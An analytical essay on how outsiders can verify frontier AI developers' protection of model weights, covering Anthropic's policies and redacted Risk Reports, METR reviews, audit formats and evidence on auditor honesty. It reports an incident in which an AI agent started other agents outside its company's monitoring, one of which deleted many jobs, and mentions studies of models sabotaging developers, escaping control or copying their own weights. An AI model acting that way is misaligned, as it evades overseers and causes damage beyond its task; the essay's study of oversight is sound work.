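| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Out of scope | Nothing |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | In scope | That they could not take the weights |

Karnofsky said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, but his impression was that the company was protected against such people. Habryka still doubted it. By the end they disagreed about how hard it is to get weights out of a partner's machine, which only confidential evidence could have settled. Habryka conceded that it is tricky to offer verifiable information without helping attackers.

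Anthropic could have said publicly, at no risk, whether it counts a Google executive as an insider. The answer would not help a thief, but customers would learn which people the promise covers. Someone who knew only that Anthropic met ASL-3 would not have known that the number of people counted as insiders might differ by thousands depending on the definition.

### Two Risk Reports and their redactions

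Karnofsky concluded from the dispute that the policy was probably too detailed, and said he would push for the next version to be clearer. Version 3 took effect in February 2026. It dropped the lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid", and instead introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and the strength of its protections every three to six months.

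The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a two-page appendix on weight security. It lists ten controls, among them the limits on outgoing data, the two-party approval and the allowlisting from 2025. Four more are meant to make a stolen password or login less useful:

- Staff log in with hardware keys that do not work on fake websites.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can connect to systems containing weights.
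- Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

The remaining three prevent weights from being stored outside the company's perimeter, separate sensitive networks from others, and search activity logs for anomalies. Nearly all ten had appeared in some form in the May 2025 report, but the list added specifics for some of them, such as the hourly login.

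Anthropic is more candid about the scope of its protections in the appendix than in the 2025 announcement. It says that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods would take security investments beyond what it has achieved. But the report defines a sophisticated insider as an "insider" with certain kinds of access, which leaves unclear whether a cloud company's employee counts as an insider. The report also describes that access in two ways, with one passage mentioning only people with persistent access and a footnote adding those who can request time-limited access.

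Anthropic marks where it has removed text from the report. One mark follows the description of two-party approval, so readers know that the full version contains more detail about that control. Anthropic also removed an entire neighbouring appendix, citing public safety in a footnote. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of the report's section on automated research, which is a separate subject from weight security.

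Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to a blog post on its security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report runs to 186 pages and again lists ten controls. This time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six, so the public knows that most of the controls have limitations the company considers too sensitive to publish. If the six were spread at random, the chance that none of the redacted caveats applied to the limits on outgoing data, the two-party approval or the monitoring would be one in thirty.

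The redaction is reasonable, since a caveat might identify a system that a control does not yet cover. But it also prevents readers from judging whether the caveats are trivial, so a list of ten controls with six unknown limitations is weaker evidence than it appears.

Developers are more believable when they say what their security does not cover than when they say what it does, because a company gains little by inventing its own weaknesses. In August, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new chains of software flaws from the threats its security is meant to stop, and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. Its statement about itself deserves more weight than its statement about rivals, whose systems it presumably has not inspected. A company does benefit from claiming less, however, because a modest claim is easier to meet.

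Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. The models are improving faster than the defences, which helps attackers. And stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company makes it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts, or to copy their abilities by training another model on their answers.

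The weights are also worth more to a thief than they were in May 2025. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the theft of this model would be extremely bad and that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. The ASL-3 controls may have become stronger since May 2025, but the public description of which attackers they should stop has hardly changed.

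### A plan with its past versions attached

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security and other protections. The company says it redacts the public version to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which appoints some of the directors) and all full-time employees receive the full text, so the redactions do not hide anything from a dishonest employee.

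Anthropic's main security goal aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it was building more data centres of its own.

Outsiders can test the Roadmap in one respect, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old wording. For example, it shows that in April 2026 the company planned, as part of a project on extreme security, to simulate research on isolated networks with matching physical security, on a very small scale. The first phase, due by 15 May, was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

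Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader list of improvements. It added that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. RAND's benchmark for SL5, the top level, requires such a network for weights outside production use, so Anthropic was in effect admitting that it doubted SL5 could be reached in that time.

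In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It said it had made the inventory, built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also said it had not focused on the physical security controls. Outsiders can compare this report with the original announcement and see the gap between what Anthropic planned and what it did. They cannot examine the prototypes, however, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met a goal.

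This is still better evidence than an undated promise like the one made in 2023. If a developer states a goal, sets a date and preserves the wording, critics can hold it to that goal, and the developer doesn't have to describe any of its defences in detail.

### Scorecards built from documents

Several groups use such documents to grade developers for the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

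Neither number is a security rating. The Index had six subject areas that year, including governance and information sharing, but none was devoted to protecting weights. SaferAI assesses protection against theft as one part of how a company treats risk. AI Lab Watch gave security its own category, but Stein-Perlman also had to rely mainly on what companies had made public.

Suppose that Larkspur AI, the invented developer, has SL4 defences and publishes nothing about them, while a rival at SL2 publishes a long framework with clear goals. A scorecard based on published documents would rank the rival first. That ranking would be accurate about openness, but a customer who took it as a measure of protection against theft would choose the less secure company.

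The two qualities may still go together to some extent. A company that hasn't decided which attackers it wants to stop will find it hard to write a specific framework, so a vague one is a mild warning sign. Scorecards also help readers catch things they would miss on their own, such as a promise that lapsed without announcement or a framework with no security target.

Only people who have seen a developer's systems can provide evidence of the security level it has reached. The Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 cited assessments by such people. The report is consistent with what Anthropic publishes, since a company that excludes insiders with access to the weights from the threats it protects against would fall short of SL3. But this agreement only weakly supports the report, because many different sets of defences would fit the same description.

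### Thefts that came to light

The two leaks that RAND counted, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, became known because someone posted the files online. Meta had given its model to outside researchers, and within about a week anyone could download a copy. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the company's model. Both models leaked through people outside the developer with legitimate access to the weights, the kind of route that Habryka and Anthropic argued over.

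Other intrusions took longer to become public. In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied discussions about the design of its technology. The intruder apparently did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff that April, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential designs and other documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year, beginning in May 2022. He did not take model weights. Google has a large and experienced security team, but it discovered the copying only around the end of 2023, well over a year after it began. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Microsoft, which hosts other developers' models, took about seven weeks to notice Russian state hackers who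 entered its corporate email in November 2023.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how, in April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key let them use the restricted Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and says they did not reach any weights. The two weeks are more relevant to theft than the 90-minute response time, because a thief copying ten megabytes per second could take about 12 terabytes in two weeks, unless limits on outgoing data slowed the transfer or set off an alarm.

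The same report describes two other incidents that Anthropic did not notice as they happened. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions, an obvious sign that a thief who only copied files would not have left.

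In the other, a setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests in traffic from outside contractors, and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. The incident shows how one mistake can remove both a protection and the record that would have revealed its absence, though it did not involve weights. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all three incidents, since few outsiders would otherwise have heard of them.

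The lack of public reports that a developer's weights were stolen is weak evidence that nobody has stolen them, because the public learns of a theft only if the developer notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a thief took a developer's weights in the past year. If developers notice half of all thefts, and half of those they notice become public, the public learns of one theft in four. Hearing of no theft then lowers the probability from 20 percent to about 16 percent. If nine thefts in ten became public, hearing of none would lower it to about 2 percent. A legal duty to report thefts would make disclosure more likely, but it would not reveal thefts that the developer had missed.

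The lack of reported thefts is also better evidence about some thieves than others. A gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim, and a person who leaks weights for fame or on principle has to post them somewhere. An intelligence service that wants to use the model has good reason to keep the theft secret, and Anthropic says it could not reliably stop such an attacker.

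## Audits and certificates that report a conclusion and withhold the detail

Companies that store other people's data had this problem long before AI developers did. A hospital that keeps patient records on a cloud company's servers wants to know that the records are secure, but the cloud company can't send its network plans to every hospital that asks. The usual solution is an audit, in which an independent party gets access to non-public information and checks the company against stated criteria. The auditor then writes a detailed report for a few readers and a short one for everyone else.

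### Long reports and short ones

American accountants use the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report format. The company describes its system and the controls it relies on, and an accounting firm tests those controls against the profession's criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists each control tested and the result. That list would help a thief, so only readers such as customers, business partners and regulators may see the report, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement.

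A SOC 3 report comes from the same kind of examination, and anyone may read it. It contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by the company's management and a short description of the system, but no test results. A reader learns that an accounting firm, which could lose its licence over a bad audit, found the controls good enough to meet the company's commitments to its customers over a stated period.

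The reader of a SOC 3 report doesn't learn about failed tests. Suppose Larkspur's auditor checks 25 of last year's requests for access to the weights and finds two that nobody approved. The auditor may decide that other controls made up for the lapse, give a clean opinion and list the two requests in the SOC 2 report but not in the SOC 3 report. Samples can also miss a problem. If 2 percent of all requests had no approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time.

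ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company identifies information security risks, decides what to do about them and checks that it has done it. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a shorter visit each year. The certificate gives little more than the company's name, the scope and the dates. The detail is in the statement of applicability, where the company lists which of the standard's reference controls (93 in the 2022 edition) it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. Companies usually keep this statement private.

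A certificate therefore proves that a company has a working routine for managing risk within the stated scope. The company decides how much risk to accept. Larkspur could record theft by a foreign intelligence service as a risk it accepts and still earn the certificate.

The payment-card industry leaves companies less choice. Its Data Security Standard prescribes controls for anyone who handles card numbers. At a large company, an approved assessor writes a Report on Compliance, which describes the evidence for each requirement and can run to hundreds of pages. The company and the assessor also sign a short Attestation of Compliance that gives the result for each main requirement, and the company can show this to customers. Because everyone has to meet the same requirements, attestations from two companies mean roughly the same thing. But smaller companies may assess themselves, so a reader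 has to check who did the assessment.

| Format | Document for a few readers | Short document | What the short document proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and SOC 3 | SOC 2 report, with tests and results | SOC 3 report | An accountant found that the controls met the company's commitments over a period |
| ISO 27001 | Statement of applicability | Certificate | The company manages its risks systematically, within a scope |
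| Payment cards | Report on Compliance | Attestation of Compliance | The company met fixed requirements for systems that handle card numbers |

A company could hold all three and still lose its weights to a state. The criteria don't name a class of attacker, so an auditor can finish the work without asking whether an operation with 100 people and $10 million would succeed. Much of what such an operation would do is also hard to see in an ordinary audit. An auditor can check whether staff install updates on time, which matters a lot against amateurs and small-time criminals. But state attackers can find and use flaws that vendors don't know about, and no update exists for those.

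An audit's scope may also leave out the weights. A payment-card assessor has no reason to look at them, and an ISO 27001 certificate may cover only the service that customers use. In a SOC 2 audit, the company can exclude its data-centre provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's own report. Habryka's dispute with Anthropic was about that gap, since he thought the weights were most exposed in other companies' data centres.

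### How much an auditor takes on trust

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a form of audit for frontier developers. It would cover four kinds of risk, including information security, which covers model theft. The auditor would check the developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

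| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly facts about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
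| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Risks across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Larkspur requires two people to approve any access to the weights. An AAL-1 auditor might read the written rule and a log of approvals that Larkspur exported, and would have to trust that the log was complete. An AAL-2 auditor could choose which weights to examine, question the engineers in person and look for copies of the weights that the rule doesn't cover, but would probably still trust the software that writes the log. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect Larkspur presenting a false log and hiding the accurate one.

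Even at AAL-4 the auditor rules out only deception by the company. If an intelligence service has copied the weights without anyone at Larkspur noticing, everyone the auditor interviews will honestly say they know of no theft.

Assessments today are short by the standards of this scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

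An auditor of weight security needs to see the most sensitive documents a developer has, and Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the exposure. A few members of the audit team can read the documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI model can summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over. If the auditor sees only the summary, nobody outside the company can notice the model's mistakes. Reading on site seems safer for now, at least for the controls on which the audit's conclusion depends.

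### When one system stands for the company

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a company and treats the result as covering the whole. They want auditors to look at software, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, because a failure in any of these can undo good work in the others. For example, even a perfect approval system for access to weights gives little protection if the chief executive can order an engineer to switch it off.

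The error can be large even when the audited part is excellent. Suppose an auditor finds that the public service, one of RAND's five environments for weights, has a 95 percent chance of withstanding a given attacker for a year. Suppose also that the other four, which nobody has audited, each have an 80 percent chance. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so all five environments must hold. If they are independent, the chance of that is about 39 percent, and a customer who applied the 95 percent figure to the whole company would be badly misled.

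Brundage and colleagues think an accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change daily.

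Because the public would see only a summary or redacted version of the audit report, it would have to trust whoever prepared that version. A developer could mislead readers without writing anything false by publishing only the flattering sentences from a critical report. One remedy is a fair-summary attestation, in which the auditor states that the public version fairly represents the full report and that nothing left out would change the conclusion.

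METR has published a short statement of this kind. In a pilot exercise in early 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers who have the same question as METR, but not those who want to know something else, such as whether a thief could copy the weights, because METR might have considered redacted facts about theft unimportant to its own conclusions.

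### A reviewer who sees what the public cannot

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing down how an outsider should judge its redactions. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and try to give a brief reason. The policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as common reasons. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, which makes it harder for the company to use one of these reasons to hide something embarrassing.

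An external reviewer gets the full text too, except for passages that Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or to keep its legal rights. The reviewer has to cover four points about the redactions:

- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons are right
- whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether any removed passage matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic

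Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. These rules would suit a report on weight security well, but the policy doesn't guarantee that such a report will ever be reviewed this way. Anthropic must commission an external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research, by the policy's definition, and the redactions are so significant that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. If Anthropic finds that its models can't automate AI research by that definition, it can redact every caveat about its security without triggering a review.

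Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in any case. It had not done so when thezvi wrote about the August 2026 report, which has redacted caveats on six of its ten security controls.

The policy also requires the wrong expertise for assessing weight security. Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers and could give the security part to specialists, but they would still have only 30 days to comment. That may be enough to judge an argument on paper, but verifying RAND's 262 controls for SL3 in that time would mean checking almost nine a day.

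About once a year, a third party separately checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without assessing whether the weights are safe.

### What METR found under the redactions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since October 2025, when it received redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's March 2026 review, the clearest example of the process, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer or others. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would help people misuse its models, and commercially sensitive text whose public benefit did not justify publishing it.

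METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from its report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without teaching the public much about the risk. It thought, though, that one of the four passages Anthropic had marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic's stated reason for removing the fifth was public safety, and METR wanted it to add "operational security". METR also thought that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm.

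Outsiders can learn from such comments that METR found nothing in the five redacted passages that greatly influenced its conclusions, without learning what the passages contain. Its mild verdict on the redactions is more believable because METR found "significant issues" elsewhere with the reasoning behind several of Anthropic's claims.

METR's access to private information also led Anthropic to revise the report. METR received the draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back its comments two weeks later. After the revisions, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

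During this pilot phase, Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It didn't, and METR rephrased only one point to reveal less. But veto power weakens the evidence from every favourable review, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one was blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR announce throughout that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if none had appeared.

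A second case, from May, shows why someone other than the company should vouch for a summary. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR concluded that the published sentence was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore has two versions, the original and one updated to account for the correction, and METR recommends reading the original.

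The inaccuracy was small, but nobody could have found it from the public text. The claim "ten controls are in place" could be wrong in the same way if one of the ten covers only half of the machines and that caveat is redacted.

The May case also showed that a review of redactions can miss material that was never in the report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section, which relied heavily on surveys and internal monitoring that Anthropic described only in summary. METR did not assess whether it was right to leave the rest out. A company can therefore avoid comments on its redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report from the start.

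METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but called the evidence in the report inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports of the dangerous ability after months of public use. A reviewer of weight security could not rely on a lack of public reports, because the public would have nothing to report if a thief used stolen weights in secret.

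None of these reviews assessed how well Anthropic protects its weights. The subject came up in passing in February, when Anthropic argued that its weights were protected against some forms of insider risk. METR mostly agreed, but noted that Claude probably has more places to look for a way around the controls than any single employee. For the August 2026 Risk Report, METR reviewed the sections on misaligned models and automated research, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Neither reviewer's task included reading the six redacted security caveats and judging whether Anthropic should have removed them.

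### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In October 2026 Anthropic greatly expanded METR's access, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as its own risk assessors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can still demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

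Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio began, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. A favourable report from an evaluator who needed permission to publish is weaker evidence than the same report from METR.

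Developers were reluctant to give up control of publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters account of the negotiations, in which two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve full reports. The companies also worried that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors, so they considered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

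An audit of weight security adds to that worry, because every auditor with a login is one more person a spy could bribe or impersonate. But the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, and could read settings, watch an engineer request access and check the logs from an account that can't open the files.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and linked them to its promises under a White House accord. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each assessor will examine:

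| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a further study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
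| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

None of these assignments covers the protection of weights against theft. METR's study of monitoring might cover attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the company, but OpenAI and METR have not settled what the study will include. In these agreements, OpenAI uses "safeguards" to mean protections against its models' behaviour. A customer who heard that four independent bodies were checking OpenAI's safeguards could easily assume that the checks included protection against theft.

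The agreements would need different terms for a security audit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, intellectual property or "security risks". Almost everything an auditor would want to know about weight protection poses a security risk if it leaks, so OpenAI could use that exception to withhold most of the evidence.

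Apollo's contact with staff is also limited. It can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, or after informing the company. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Both restrictions would be serious for a security auditor, because the engineer who knows that a control has stopped working may not be on the approved list, and employees are more likely to mention a workaround in a chat than in a policy document.

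Apollo obtained some terms that a security auditor should copy. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal, so outsiders can at least learn that the company would not answer a question.

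### A public audit statement for weights

An auditor could fit the important facts about weight security on one page. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The statement below adapts that structure to Larkspur and its fictional model, Larkspur-3.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | All copies of the Larkspur-3 weights used for training, research, internal work and the public service, including those in two partner companies' data centres |
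| Exclusions | Copies on customers' own premises; earlier models; operations by states (RAND's classes OC4 and OC5) |
| Criteria | RAND's control list for SL3, August 2026 edition. "Insider" means anyone, at Larkspur or a partner, who can reach a machine that processes the weights |
| Result | Larkspur has 251 of the 262 controls in place. For 8 more it uses measures that we consider equivalent, and the other 3 do not apply to its systems |
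| Security level | SL3. In our judgement, a crime syndicate or a dishonest insider would probably fail to steal the weights |
| Assurance level | AAL-2. We chose our own samples and interviewed staff in private. We relied on Larkspur's software for recording where copies exist |
| Date | We examined the systems from 11 January to 26 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 26 September 2027 |
| Events that void it | A new site or partner receives a copy; an intruder reaches a system that holds the weights; Larkspur suspends any of the controls for more than seven days; we learn that Larkspur gave us false information |
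| Fair summary | We have read the full report, including everything withheld here. Nothing in it would change these conclusions or make this summary misleading |

The statement gives the number of substitute measures, eight, without naming them. The number is almost useless to a thief, but it shows customers that the auditor used some judgement, which they can ask Larkspur about in confidence. The statement also defines "insider", which prevents the kind of argument Habryka and Karnofsky had over Anthropic's policy.

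The exclusions help thieves more, because they point to the copies on customers' premises. A competent thief would guess that such copies exist even if Larkspur left that line out, as it might prefer to. A bank that runs Larkspur-3 on its own machines needs to know that the audit doesn't cover those machines, because a customer's employee can leak a model, as happened to Mistral.

An audit statement valid for six months expires much sooner than an ISO 27001 certificate, which is valid for three years. Suppose that each month has a 5 percent chance of a change that would make the finding untrue. The finding would have a 74 percent chance of still holding after six months, and a 16 percent chance after three years. A shorter validity period requires more frequent audits, but in the later ones auditors can concentrate on what has changed.

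Larkspur's engineers would usually be the first to know that one of the voiding events had occurred, so the contract must require the company to tell the auditor. The auditor could then mark the statement as withdrawn on a public page, without giving the reason. Posting that notice on the day an intruder gets in could still be dangerous, because it would show other thieves that something had gone wrong. A reasonable compromise is to warn customers and the government in confidence at once, and allow up to 30 days before the public notice so that Larkspur can repair the damage. The statement should then mention the possible delay, since anyone who checks the page during that time may be relying on a finding that no longer holds.

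## Evidence on whether certificates, ratings and auditors can be trusted

Larkspur would normally choose and pay the auditor who signs a statement like the one above. An auditor who reports too many problems risks losing the client. Researchers can test whether this makes auditors report falsely only if they can learn the truth about the audited company from another source. Four economists did this with factory pollution in India, where a second team can repeat the auditor's measurements.

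### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure the pollution in its waste water and smoke. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years and may take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose the right to work as an auditor.

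*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Together with the state's pollution regulator, they ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one:

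- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

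Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. These are the figures for particles in smoke:

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old (the plant chooses and pays) | 73 percent | 19 percent |
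| New | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent, though the table shows that some auditors still understated their readings.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

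About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters had cut back. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest audits probably had the most effect on the worst polluters because they faced the most serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent when the excess was less than half the limit.

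Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure.

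### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

Voluntary certification creates a different problem. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year to certify their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked TRUSTe's members against data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

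Edelman found that, among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with a TRUSTe seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 percent of those without one. The difference remained when he controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people or companies that others least want to accept it. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses has a lot to gain from looking honest, and it could get the seal easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices.

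A certificate should raise a reader's confidence only if good companies are more likely to obtain it than bad ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified about 17 of every 10,000 sites that passed SiteAdvisor's tests and 38 of every 10,000 that failed. Sites with the seal were therefore more likely to fail than sites without it, although nearly 95 percent of them passed.

TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because it earned a fee from every site it certified and nothing from those it turned away. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had not required any member to change anything in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. It even told users, in its terms, not to rely on its certifications. In Edelman's reconstruction, the share of untrustworthy members rose from 0 of 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. He had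 to judge past members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without affecting Edelman's result, since a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, tested for things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as the volume of email a site sends. But visitors who saw the word "trust" probably didn't know which behaviour the rules left out.

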